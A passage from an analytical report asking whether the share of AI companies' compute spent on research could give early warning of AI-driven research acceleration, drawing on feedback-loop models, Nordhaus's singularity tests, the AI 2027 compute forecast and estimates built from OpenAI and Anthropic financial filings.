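|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | over 100% | over 100% |
| 1.0 | 51% | 103% |
| 2.1 | 24% | 49% |

Where the answer is over 100%, the loop can't sustain itself at any level of spending. In the other cases, a spending figure would be worth watching. Unlike the research share of compute, this ratio doesn't cancel out, because it affects how much research improves when AI improves, as well as how much research the company does.

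Nobody outside the companies knows the share spent on inference, and it can't be inferred from the capital share. A capital share of 80% could include 70% for inference or only 5%. With an r of 1 and a γ of 0.3, a company spending 70% on inference would be well past the threshold, while one spending 5% would be far below it.

Cunningham and colleagues name three big unknowns that companies could help resolve: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how much models contribute to research (such as the share of technical advances AI produces), and how research spending divides among people, data, experiments and internal inference. Their list does not include how companies divide compute between research and customers.

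It does have an indirect role once the number of chips can grow. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which improve the AI further. In a fuller version of the model, this economic loop adds to the software loop, so the two together can pass the threshold when neither would alone. A company that moves compute from research to customers might then afford more research a year later.

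### A reproduction number for AI research

Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences arrives at a similar threshold in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Epidemiologists use a reproduction number for how many people each infected person goes on to infect. If it is above 1, an outbreak grows. Burtsev's equivalent for AI research is

reproduction number = recursive gain × operational closure ÷ frontier hardening

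Recursive gain is how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity. Operational closure is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment. Frontier hardening is how quickly further progress gets harder. An extra improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if the reproduction number is above 1, and its effect fades if the number is below 1.

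In the basic model, more spending doesn't change this number because it brings forward the gains from better AI and the harder problems by the same amount. Compute could raise the number if a company used it to remove a bottleneck, for example by testing more of the ideas its agents produce.

Burtsev illustrates the difference with invented networks of research groups. In one, rival blocs put in 20% more effort than a reference case but share relatively little. In another, groups put in 20% less effort but share improvements freely. The high-effort network reaches AGI (AI that is competent across a broad range of tasks) in 9.0 years, and the low-effort network in 9.8. But the high-effort network then takes another 4.5 years to reach a much higher level of capability, while the low-effort network takes 2.8, so the low-effort network gets there first.

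In the low-effort network, each group's reproduction number is below 1 on its own. The network's number exceeds 1 only because the groups learn from each other, so nobody could detect from a single company's accounts that the network had passed 1.

In the model, a loop can also become self-sustaining before anyone notices, because progress just above the threshold looks like an ordinary speed-up. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number peaks at about 1.06 and falls back below 1 before AI reaches the AGI level. The extra feedback still means that AI reaches that level in 13 years instead of 24.

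The length of a development cycle also limits how quickly gains can build up. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much the company spends. All these scenarios use assumed settings, so they show what the model allows and are not forecasts.

Burtsev's list of things to measure includes the three parts of the reproduction number, the length of the development cycle and how far improvements spread between organisations. It doesn't include a spending share, but it does include research productivity per unit of resources, which outsiders can't calculate without knowing what the company spent. Spending figures would therefore be useful as a denominator even if the share gave no warning by itself.

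### Nordhaus's tests for the whole economy

Economists have tried to use shares as a warning before, on a larger scale. In the January 2017 revision of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus asked whether computing was about to make economic growth accelerate without limit. He published the final version in 2021.

His model has two inputs, labour and information capital such as computers and software. If information capital can replace labour easily enough (an elasticity of substitution above 1), it makes up a growing share of production as it improves. Information capital also helps produce more information capital, so growth speeds up.

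In this model, the capital share (the part of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers) is an early sign. Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improved by 10% a year. Growth took about 70 years to rise past the top of his chart. The capital share climbed observably for a long time before it passed 80%, at around the time the economy reached his threshold of 20% growth a year.

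He then proposed six tests and applied them to American data.

| Test | Result | Extrapolated date |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | – |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | – |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | More than 100 years away |
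| Official figures are missing rapid productivity growth | Negative | – |

Both positive results are shares. Capital's share of income had been rising by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, and Nordhaus extrapolated that trend until the share reached 80%. He called this method primitive, and noted that some analysts attributed much of the rise to housing or measurement errors. Productivity was growing by only about 1% a year, far below the peak growth rate of the 1950s. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

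The economist Robin Hanson responded in *Failed Singularity Model* that the data contradicted four of the model's six predictions. He also pointed out that growth accelerates in the model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The tests are therefore limited as evidence about recursive self-improvement, in which AI changes the rate of innovation. A straight-line trend fitted to past data would also miss a change that began suddenly.

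The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now repeats three of the tests every month, alongside other measures. It dropped the tests for substitution and missing productivity because both are hard to measure regularly. It also dropped the test for capital relative to output because that ratio could move either way. The ratio might rise at first if machines multiply before they raise output much, but it should eventually fall as each machine produces more.

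In July 2026 the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation overall. It found strong evidence in capital's share of income and in the share of business assets made up of software and research, and mild evidence in the share of equipment used for information processing. Growth in output and productivity was close to normal.

The lab compares each measure with its estimated level in 2010 and deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. So a capital share that has been climbing since long before chatbots can score as "strong" even if nothing changed when modern AI arrived. Nordhaus saw the same pattern of rising shares and ordinary growth nine years earlier. Either the shares give decades of warning or they have been rising mostly for other reasons, and we can't tell which from the data so far.

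### When the share would move

A company's self-improvement spending share could rise before an acceleration if its managers order chips because they expect one, and investors may act on that expectation even earlier. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets depend largely on what investors expect, and much less on current revenue. But if managers and investors are too optimistic, the share rises just as much and no acceleration follows.

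The share would rise at about the same time as the acceleration if managers waited for proof and could then act quickly. A company that controls its own data centres can reassign chips from customers to research within days, if it is willing to give customers worse service. An outsider with weekly figures might see the change almost as it happened.

The share would lag where extra research compute depends on an annual budget or a delivery of new chips. A fixed delay matters more when the feedback loop is strong. Suppose a company orders chips after its second doubling of software quality and waits 12 months for them. If r is 0.7, the chips arrive before the third doubling is complete. If r is 2, the software has doubled twice more and is well into a fifth doubling before the order appears in the share.

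## Forecasts of how compute would shift as research is automated

In April 2025, Romeo Dean forecast how the leading AI company would divide its compute in each period through the end of 2027. The forecast supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group whose members include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its research during 2027 and ends the year with AI far better than people at almost all mental work.

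### From training runs to experiments

Dean used OpenAI in 2024 as the starting point. The totals in the table are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same processing power. The research share is the sum of the first four rows.

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Jan–Mar 2027 | Jul–Sep 2027 | Oct–Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 22% | 20% |
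| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 28% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Monitoring other models | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| **Research share of compute** | 65% | 68% | 70% | 77% | 78% | 83% |
| Total (H100-equivalents) | 0.25m | 1m | 4m | 7m | 12m | 15m |

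Training's share of compute shrinks because OpenBrain starts no large pretraining runs in 2027. It keeps improving the model it trained in 2026 and uses most of its new chips for other work. Generating synthetic data takes a slightly larger share because the company needs the data for those improvements.

Compute for experiments grows the most. OpenBrain uses 1.5 times as much compute on experiments as on AI researchers in 2026, and nearly six times as much by the end of 2027. Dean expects the company to run short of chips for testing ideas once AI does the research labour. For the same reason, the AI researchers never take more than 6% of compute, because with more of them the company would have plenty of labour and too few experiments for it to work on. In the economists' terms, Dean treats labour and experiments as complements. By the end of 2027, that 6% is enough to run about 600,000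 copies.

Customers' share of OpenBrain's compute falls from a third to about an eighth, mainly because the company delays releasing models that are so useful in its own research. OpenBrain has 60 times as many chips at the end of 2027 as in 2024, so the number serving customers still grows from about 80,000 to about 2 million. Research compute grows about 77-fold.

The research share alone would have given little warning of these changes. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026. AI 2027's compute forecast puts the speed-up at fourfold in the first quarter of 2027, fiftyfold in the third and two-thousandfold in the fourth. Between the first and third quarters, the speed-up grows more than tenfold, but the research share rises by only one percentage point. The share's largest jump, from 70% to 77%, comes in the quarter when AI takes over the company's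 coding, so even in this scenario the share at best rises at the same time as that event, not before it. The split within research changes much more, with experiments and AI researchers together going from 10% of all compute in 2026 to 41% at the end of 2027.

Dean calls this part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast", in contrast to the sections on how many chips the world will make and who will use them. The scenario also describes its forecasts as much less certain after 2026, and says the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

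### Models that forecast investment or assume a split

Earlier modelling dealt mostly with how much money would flow into AI. In a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how quickly AI might go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing practically all of them. His model starts with a guess at how much compute it would take to train the more capable system with 2020 algorithms. Better algorithms then reduce the amount needed, while growing investment buys more chips. Investment accelerates once AI proves economically useful. That could happen whether companies spent the new money on experiments or on serving customers, so we can learn little from it about the share spent on research.

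Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), calculates how compute divides between training and inference when a benevolent planner chooses investment for the whole economy. The model makes rapid expansion costly, so the planner can't build chips and data centres all at once. The result is a forecast only if we assume that somebody makes the best choice for everyone, whereas an AI company has rivals, investors and contracts with customers. The split between training and inference also differs from the split between research and customers, because companies run some inference for their own research.

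With its original settings, Davidson's model gave 2040 as the date when AI could do nearly all cognitive tasks. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and the updated model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

The AI Futures Project has since moved its own dates later. Its original model, with median settings, forecast that AI would match the best human coders in January 2027, while its December 2025 model forecast December 2031. About two years of the delay came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Another year came from counting experiment compute as an input, which the earlier model had left out. The earlier model had therefore treated labour as the only input, even though the scenario's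 compute forecast treated experiments as the main bottleneck in 2027.

The new model assigns fixed percentages of a company's compute to training, experiments and AI coders, so it does not forecast how the split would change as AI takes over the research. The developers considered having the company choose the best split but found it hard to define "best". For example, if the aim were to have the most capable model possible on 31 December, the company should use all its compute for experiments until some date in the year and then switch it all to training, which no real company does.

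In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which moved its forecasts slightly earlier. The model now simulates the leading system's training run, which lets the group estimate what would happen if a government limited the compute available for AI development. In that analysis, research compute is a quantity that policy changes rather than a sign of automation. The group also extrapolates from revenue, but it acknowledges that this method ignores changes in the share of compute used for inference. Its other recent scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation to governments and doesn't try to predict what companies will do.

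### OpenAI's plans for 2030

Others expect customers to use most of the compute. *Allocation Layer*, an anonymous modelling project, assumes that inference takes 55% of compute in 2024, 60% in 2030 and 65% in 2040. The modeller chose these percentages as inputs, so they are weak evidence.

OpenAI's projections for investors are better evidence, because the company relies on them to raise money. Muppidi and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* reported that the company expected to spend $665 billion on running and training its AI through 2030. Training makes up nearly $440 billion of that, or about two-thirds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* gives a lower total, which would put training's share nearer three-quarters.

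Over the whole period, OpenAI plans to spend most of its compute budget on making models, as Dean would expect, but the balance shifts towards serving customers by the end. Digital Today, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on compute for research in 2028. Briefly's *OpenAI doesn't expect to be profitable until at least 2030* says that spending would rise slightly in 2029 and then drop below $100 billion in 2030 (it prints "million", which must be a mistake). Revenue is forecast to grow to about $275 billion over the same period.

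We can roughly estimate the 2030 split between research and serving customers from OpenAI's expected gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expects margins of between 52% and 67% in the coming years. On revenue of $275 billion, serving customers would then cost between $91 billion and $132 billion. If research compute costs just under $100 billion, its share is between 43% and 52%. The true figure may be a little higher, because serving costs include some things other than compute. This forecast has research's share falling, whereas Dean's has it rising to 83% by the end of 2027.

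One reason for the difference is that a plan for investors has to show an eventual profit. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI expected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 and meaningful profits by 2030. To move from that loss to a profit, a company needs research spending to grow more slowly than sales. A falling research share may therefore reflect what investors want to see, regardless of how valuable OpenAI's managers think research will be by then.

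OpenAI has also revised these plans a lot. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* shows that the company's forecast of the cash it would burn in 2028 rose from $11 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $47 billion in the third, and to $85 billion by early 2026. Muppidi, in *OpenAI Says Its Business Will Burn $115 Billion Through 2029*, named the computing costs of developing AI as part of the bad news in the first revision. If research keeps costing more than planned, the fall that OpenAI expects in 2030 may keep being delayed.

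### Customer demand against the return on research

Dean forecasts that the leading company's annual revenue will grow from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, faster than OpenAI projects. In this forecast, the share of compute used to serve customers falls despite strong demand, because the value of research grows even faster.

Averaged over 2027, customers use about 17% of OpenBrain's compute, which brings in the $140 billion. The company would need roughly $275 billion of sales that year to keep customers at the 33% they had in 2024, assuming the same revenue per chip. OpenAI expects that level of sales in 2030. So the customer-led forecast requires either faster sales growth than Dean expected or slower growth in research compute, and OpenAI's plan relies on the second.

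According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and approached $45 billion by May. Forecasters asked to predict AI companies' combined revenue for 2025 underestimated it by about half. If demand kept growing this fast, serving customers could use most new chips even as research became more productive.

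Compute will shift from customers to research only if the return on research rises faster than the return on serving customers, which is hard to achieve when the same model is used for both. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain does this by keeping its best models to itself, which is easier with a long lead. The scenario imagined rivals three to nine months behind, but the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. A company that withheld its best model would soon lose customers to a rival that released one just as good. A close race also makes faster research more valuable, but the company would need investors willing to fund it while sales suffer.

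In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain can give research 77 times as much compute without taking any from customers, because its total compute grows so quickly. Part of that growth comes from OpenBrain's share of the world's AI chips rising from about 5% to 20%. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the world total, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. This would bring them closer to having a fixed stock of compute, the case in which the research share is most informative.

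Scarce chips can also cause a false alarm. Companies' total compute has been growing fast, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* and its other work on companies' compute, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger projects will take longer to build. If total compute grows more slowly, companies could still increase their training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger fraction of their total. Their research share would then rise even if AI did none of the research.

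### How the forecasts have done so far

Dean's forecasts of total compute have been very accurate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The midpoint is just over one million, close to the average of one million that Dean forecast for 2025. If the total quadruples again in 2026, as Epoch AI thinks likely, the average for the year will be about 4.2 million, compared with Dean's forecast of 4 million. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, somewhat more than the $40 billion *AI 2027* forecast for OpenBrain.

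The AI Futures Project has published two scorecards for the scenario as a whole. In February 2026 it judged that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, with compute mostly on schedule and revenue slightly ahead. By August it put the overall pace at 70–90%. Neither scorecard covers how companies divided their compute.

The available figures suggest that customers' share of compute rose in 2025, whereas Dean expected it to fall from 33% to 30%. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled that year, while its total spending on compute roughly tripled, from about $5.4 billion to $16 billion. That would have raised customers' share of compute spending by about a third. Their share of chip-hours probably rose less, because OpenAI had to buy some of the extra capacity at short notice and at higher prices. OpenAI's accounts are weaker evidence of the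 same shift. TechSpot reports that the cost of revenue grew 2.8-fold and research and development spending 2.5-fold. One year at one company is a weak test of Dean's forecast, particularly as the expected change was only three percentage points.

The forecast has a bigger problem with how it divides compute in its starting year, 2024. Dean gave training runs 40% of OpenAI's compute and experiments only 4%, whereas Epoch AI estimates that most of the company's research compute that year went to experiments. The 40% figure also doesn't match Dean's own example, in which 100,000 H100s spend four months on pretraining and two and a half months on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). That would use about 22% of the chip-hours the company had that year.

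Some of the disagreement is over labels, because Dean's training row includes attempts at next-generation models that Epoch AI might count as experiments. The disagreement still matters for anyone hoping to use the split within research as a warning. In Dean's table, the share of research compute outside training runs grows from 38% in 2024 to 76% at the end of 2027. But if final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, as estimated, the share outside them was already about 90% before AI was doing much of the research. The most dramatic change in the forecast could then come mostly from counting different things as training.

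The large shift of compute towards research is not due yet. In its August update, the AI Futures Project calculated that AI would take over coding in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Research's share of compute makes its largest jump at that point in Dean's forecast. The shift could come sooner, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as putting progress there several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

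None of these authors has forecast the spending share specifically as a warning sign. Dean needed the split to work out how many AI researchers OpenBrain could run, and only later, with Larsen, proposed that companies disclose how they divide their compute. The AI Futures Project is trying to predict when AI will take over coding, and OpenAI prepared its figures to raise money.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of forecasting methods, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They suggest rethinking longer timelines if, for example, AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. They want companies to measure this internally, because they think outsiders inferring it from indirect signals would get far less reliable answers.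 The indicators suggested in the review's summary also don't include the self-improvement spending share.

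## What company accounts and outside estimates show

AI companies publish more about how much compute they buy than about how they use it. Denain and Wu found enough data to study only OpenAI and two Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic first published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. The following series draws on these sources and has many gaps.

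| Company and period | All compute | Research compute | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.4bn | $5bn | Total from the press, research estimated |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16bn | – | Press |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $50bn | – | Plan, from testimony |
| Anthropic, 2023 | $0.43bn | – | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $2bn–$3bn | – | Estimated from press reports |
| Anthropic, Jan–Sep 2025 | $4.38bn | – | Filed |
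| Anthropic, Jan–Sep 2026 | $18.81bn | – | Filed, unaudited |
| Z.ai, Jul 2024–Jun 2025 | – | $216m | Filed |
| MiniMax, Oct 2024–Sep 2025 | – | $141m | Filed |

OpenAI's total for 2024 comes from The Decoder. Epoch AI cites press reports for OpenAI's 2025 figure and testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for the 2026 plan. The only figure for 2023 is the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of that year, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Anthropic's nine-month totals come from its filing, as reported by Sacra, a research firm that covers private technology companies. Anthropic's range for 2024 is based on press reports that its cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's.

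### How Epoch AI estimated research compute

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Estimating research spending from the size of released models would therefore miss most of it.

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute in the documents for their share sales, while OpenAI's $5 billion is Epoch AI's own estimate. For the final runs, Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost at all three companies. They started from the number of calculations each model's training took and converted it into money:

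cost of a run = calculations ÷ (peak speed of a chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu assumed Nvidia H800 chips, which can do 989 trillion calculations a second. They put pretraining utilisation at 15% to 35% and the price of a chip-hour at $1.50 to $3.

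For example, training a model that needed 3 × 10^24 calculations would take 3.4 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation and cost $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour. With the most favourable values in both ranges it would cost $3.6 million, and with the least favourable nearly $17 million. The estimate for a single model can therefore vary almost fivefold even if the number of calculations is known exactly.

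Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In each repetition they used the same price and utilisation for every model, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period. Errors in those two values therefore don't cancel out between models, which makes the final range wider and probably a better reflection of the real uncertainty.

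Some of the inputs are weak. Denain and Wu give utilisation during reinforcement learning as 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. Using the middle of the lower range would make that stage about three times as expensive. MiniMax's total also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which they think cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, final runs would take 12.2% of the company's research compute, with a 90% range from 6.4% to 23.5%. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the main finding looks safe because final runs would be the majority at MiniMax only if several large errors were in the same direction.

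The comparison also depends on the assumed delay between research and release. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later. A longer delay would pair the spending with different models.

They expected companies behind the frontier to use a larger share of their research compute on final runs, because a follower can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for use in training. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its percentage is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but if the explanation is right, catching up could cause a false alarm. A company that reaches the frontier can no longer copy the leaders and must run more of its own experiments, so experiments could take a growing share of its research compute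 without any help from AI.

### OpenAI's research share of compute

Epoch AI's $5 billion figure for OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and The Decoder's $5.4 billion figure for its total compute are probably based on different definitions of compute spending. Dividing the first by the second would give a research share of 93%, which can't be right because it leaves only $400 million for serving customers. That would be a tenth of OpenAI's revenue that year, which Dean put at about $4 billion, whereas the company expects the direct costs of its service to take between a third and a half of revenue in the coming years.

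If serving its models cost OpenAI between a third and a half of its revenue in 2024, it spent $1.3–2 billion on serving. Adding the $5 billion for research gives a total of $6.3–7 billion, of which research made up 71–79%.

The Decoder reported that serving costs quadrupled in 2025. That would have raised them to $5.3–8 billion, leaving $8–10.7 billion of the $16 billion for research. The research share of compute would then have fallen to 50–67%, even though research compute grew 1.6- to 2.1-fold. TechSpot reported that all research and development spending grew 2.5-fold, which suggests that the true growth in research compute was nearer the upper end of that range.

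The share of OpenAI's compute spending that goes to serving customers may have stopped falling in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the company's annualised revenue tripled in the year to August, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion. OpenAI also planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. If each dollar of revenue needs as much serving compute as before, customers' share should have stayed about the same.

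### Anthropic's totals

Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its compute spending. Compute spending, which You estimated grew fourfold a year, reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times what the company spent in 2023. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives its 2023 revenue as $41 million. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was at an annual rate of $68 billion, about 1,650 times as much. Anthropic therefore spent more than ten dollars on compute for each dollar of revenue in 2023, and 58 cents in the third quarter of 2026.

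Anthropic has also been catching up with OpenAI in compute spending. If it spends the same amount in the fourth quarter as in the third, its compute bill for 2026 will be $28.7 billion, or 57% of what OpenAI planned to spend.

These totals don't show research's share of compute spending because, as Sacra notes, the filing's figure for compute and infrastructure includes more than the cost of serving customers. This hardly matters for the early years. Even if serving customers had cost as much as Anthropic's entire revenue, research and other uses would still have made up at least 90% of its compute spending in 2023. But by the second quarter of 2026, revenue was twice the compute bill, so the same method gives no minimum.

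In the second quarter, Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue. Some of that went to research, so serving customers must have cost less than 48 cents per dollar of revenue. The next table assumes 25 cents in every quarter. The quarterly compute figures follow from Sacra's totals, the half-year total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and growth rates that Parekh, and Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, took from the filing.

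| Anthropic | Jan–Mar 2025 | Jul–Sep 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (filed) | $0.38bn | $1.38bn | $4.73bn | $11.56bn | $16.96bn |
| All compute (filed or derived) | $0.94bn | $2.05bn | $3.39bn | $5.56bn | $9.86bn |
| Serving compute (assumed) | $0.09bn | $0.35bn | $1.18bn | $2.89bn | $4.24bn |
| Research compute (remainder) | $0.85bn | $1.70bn | $2.21bn | $2.67bn | $5.62bn |
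| **Research share of compute** | 90% | 83% | 65% | 48% | 57% |

In this example, research compute grows 6.6-fold between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, but its share of total compute falls from 90% to 57% because revenue grew 45-fold and the compute budget only tenfold. On the same assumption, research accounted for about 98% of compute in 2023, 96% in 2024, 86% in the first nine months of 2025 and 56% in the first nine months of 2026.

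The 25-cent figure is a guess, and the size of the fall depends on it. At 10 cents, the research share falls from 96% in early 2025 to 79% in the second quarter of 2026. At 40 cents, it falls from 84% to 17%. The cost may also have changed, since young companies often sell their product too cheaply and give a lot of it away. But if the cost of serving was 25 cents in the second quarter of 2026, it must have been more than $1.30 in early 2025 for the research share not to have fallen. The share therefore probably fell, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

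### The jump in the third quarter of 2026

The third quarter is the most relevant to an early warning, because the estimated research share of compute rises from 48% to 57%. Anthropic's compute costs grew 77% that quarter, while its revenue grew 47%. In the previous quarter, compute costs had grown 64% and revenue 144%. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said in the same amended filing that it might soon meet its own safety threshold for dramatically faster AI progress.

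Anthropic has a simpler explanation for the cost. It bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, at prices significantly above those in its long-term contracts. If the premium was 50% and the company had bought little compute this way before, its average price would have risen by 20%, and the cost of serving customers would have risen from 25 to 30 cents per dollar of revenue. With that correction, the research share of compute would stay at 48%, and there would be no apparent warning.

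Price cuts would also have raised the cost of serving relative to revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. That alone would raise the 25 cents by only about one cent, so the expensive compute matters more.

In the third quarter, a five-cent error in the cost of serving changes the estimated research share of compute by nearly nine percentage points. The largest increase Dean forecasts for any period is seven points, in the quarter when AI takes over coding. Nobody could detect that increase from accounts like these, even if the share rose exactly as Dean expected.

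AI companies charge many customers by the token, a small piece of text or other data that a model processes. Strauss and O'Reilly want Anthropic to disclose how many tokens its models processed for customers and what each one cost, useful figures that its filing leaves out. American regulators already require oil and gas producers to report their output, average selling price and average production cost. Strauss and O'Reilly propose similar rules for AI companies so that investors can judge whether all this computing capacity will earn a return.

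The same numbers would give the research share of compute by subtraction. For example, if Anthropic had processed a thousand trillion tokens in the third quarter at a cost of $4 per million, serving would have cost $4 billion, leaving $5.86 billion, or 59%, for research and everything else. The company would also have to say whether the cost per token covered only the chips, and whether the count included tokens its own employees used.

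Anthropic would also need to count its cloud partners' chips separately. The partners' sales of Claude bring in more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue. Epoch AI estimates that counting the chips used for those sales would have added roughly a quarter to Anthropic's total at the end of 2025. If the same were true in the third quarter of 2026, and the filed costs left those chips out, counting them would lower the example's research share from 57% to 46%, with no change in what Anthropic's researchers were doing.

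### Compute against pay

The capital share of research spending is harder to estimate. It is roughly two-thirds if salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, as in the 2024 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Denain and Wu's figures for MiniMax and Z.ai don't include pay. OpenAI's costs in 2025 totaled $34 billion, according to press reports of its audited accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Compute was 47% of that, but the total includes non-research costs such as sales and administration.

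Anthropic's filing gives pay for the whole company. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports personnel costs of $489 million in the third quarter of 2025, $1.857 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.711 billion in the third. The table's estimate of the capital share of research spending uses the research compute from the earlier example and counts every employee as a researcher.

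| Anthropic | Jul–Sep 2025 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ÷ (compute + pay), whole company | 81% | 75% | 85% |
| **Capital share of research spending** (estimated) | 78% | 59% | 77% |

Since some employees work in sales or administration, the true capital share of research spending is probably higher. If only half of pay went to researchers, the estimates would be 87%, 74% and 87%. Either way, the share falls and then recovers.

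The fall is a problem for using this ratio as a warning, because Anthropic's staff reported a large gain in productivity during the same period. But total pay nearly quadrupled in nine months. Some of that increase must have come from new staff, and some may have come from higher salaries, which can cancel the rise in the ratio that higher productivity would otherwise cause. We can't separate the two using the filed totals.

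Pay in shares also makes the ratio harder to interpret. It made up $1.1 billion of Anthropic's personnel costs in the third quarter of 2026. Excluding it raises compute's share of company-wide spending on compute and pay from 85% to 94%. Personnel costs fell that quarter because some employees' share options had fully vested, so the company no longer recorded a cost for them. That fall explains only about one point of the ten-point rise in the company-wide ratio. The rest came from the larger compute bill, including the expensive short-term chips.

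### How early the accounts could give a warning

Anthropic published its third-quarter results on 2 November, about a month after the quarter ended. Outsiders had to wait years for a 2023 figure. A delay of one month is short enough for them to notice a shift that builds up over several quarters.

According to Strauss and O'Reilly, Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Much of its spending in the third quarter of 2026 was therefore based on forecasts it made in 2025, before it had the models its researchers now use. The $5 billion of short-term compute is better evidence of what its managers wanted in 2026, but they may have wanted it to serve customers rather than for research.

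Contracts for future compute should change before spending does. Rijo reports that Anthropic had signed commitments worth about $895 billion by the time of the amended filing, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate of spending, that sum would last almost 23 years, so the company expects to use far more compute than it does now. The commitments don't show whether that compute will go to research or to customers, and the company could decide after the chips arrive.

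A change in how Anthropic pays for chips could also make it misleading to compare quarters before and after the change, even if the company used its chips in the same way. Until recently it mostly bought computing services from cloud companies and recorded the cost as capacity became available. It now increasingly leases equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and accounting rules treat those leases more like investments.

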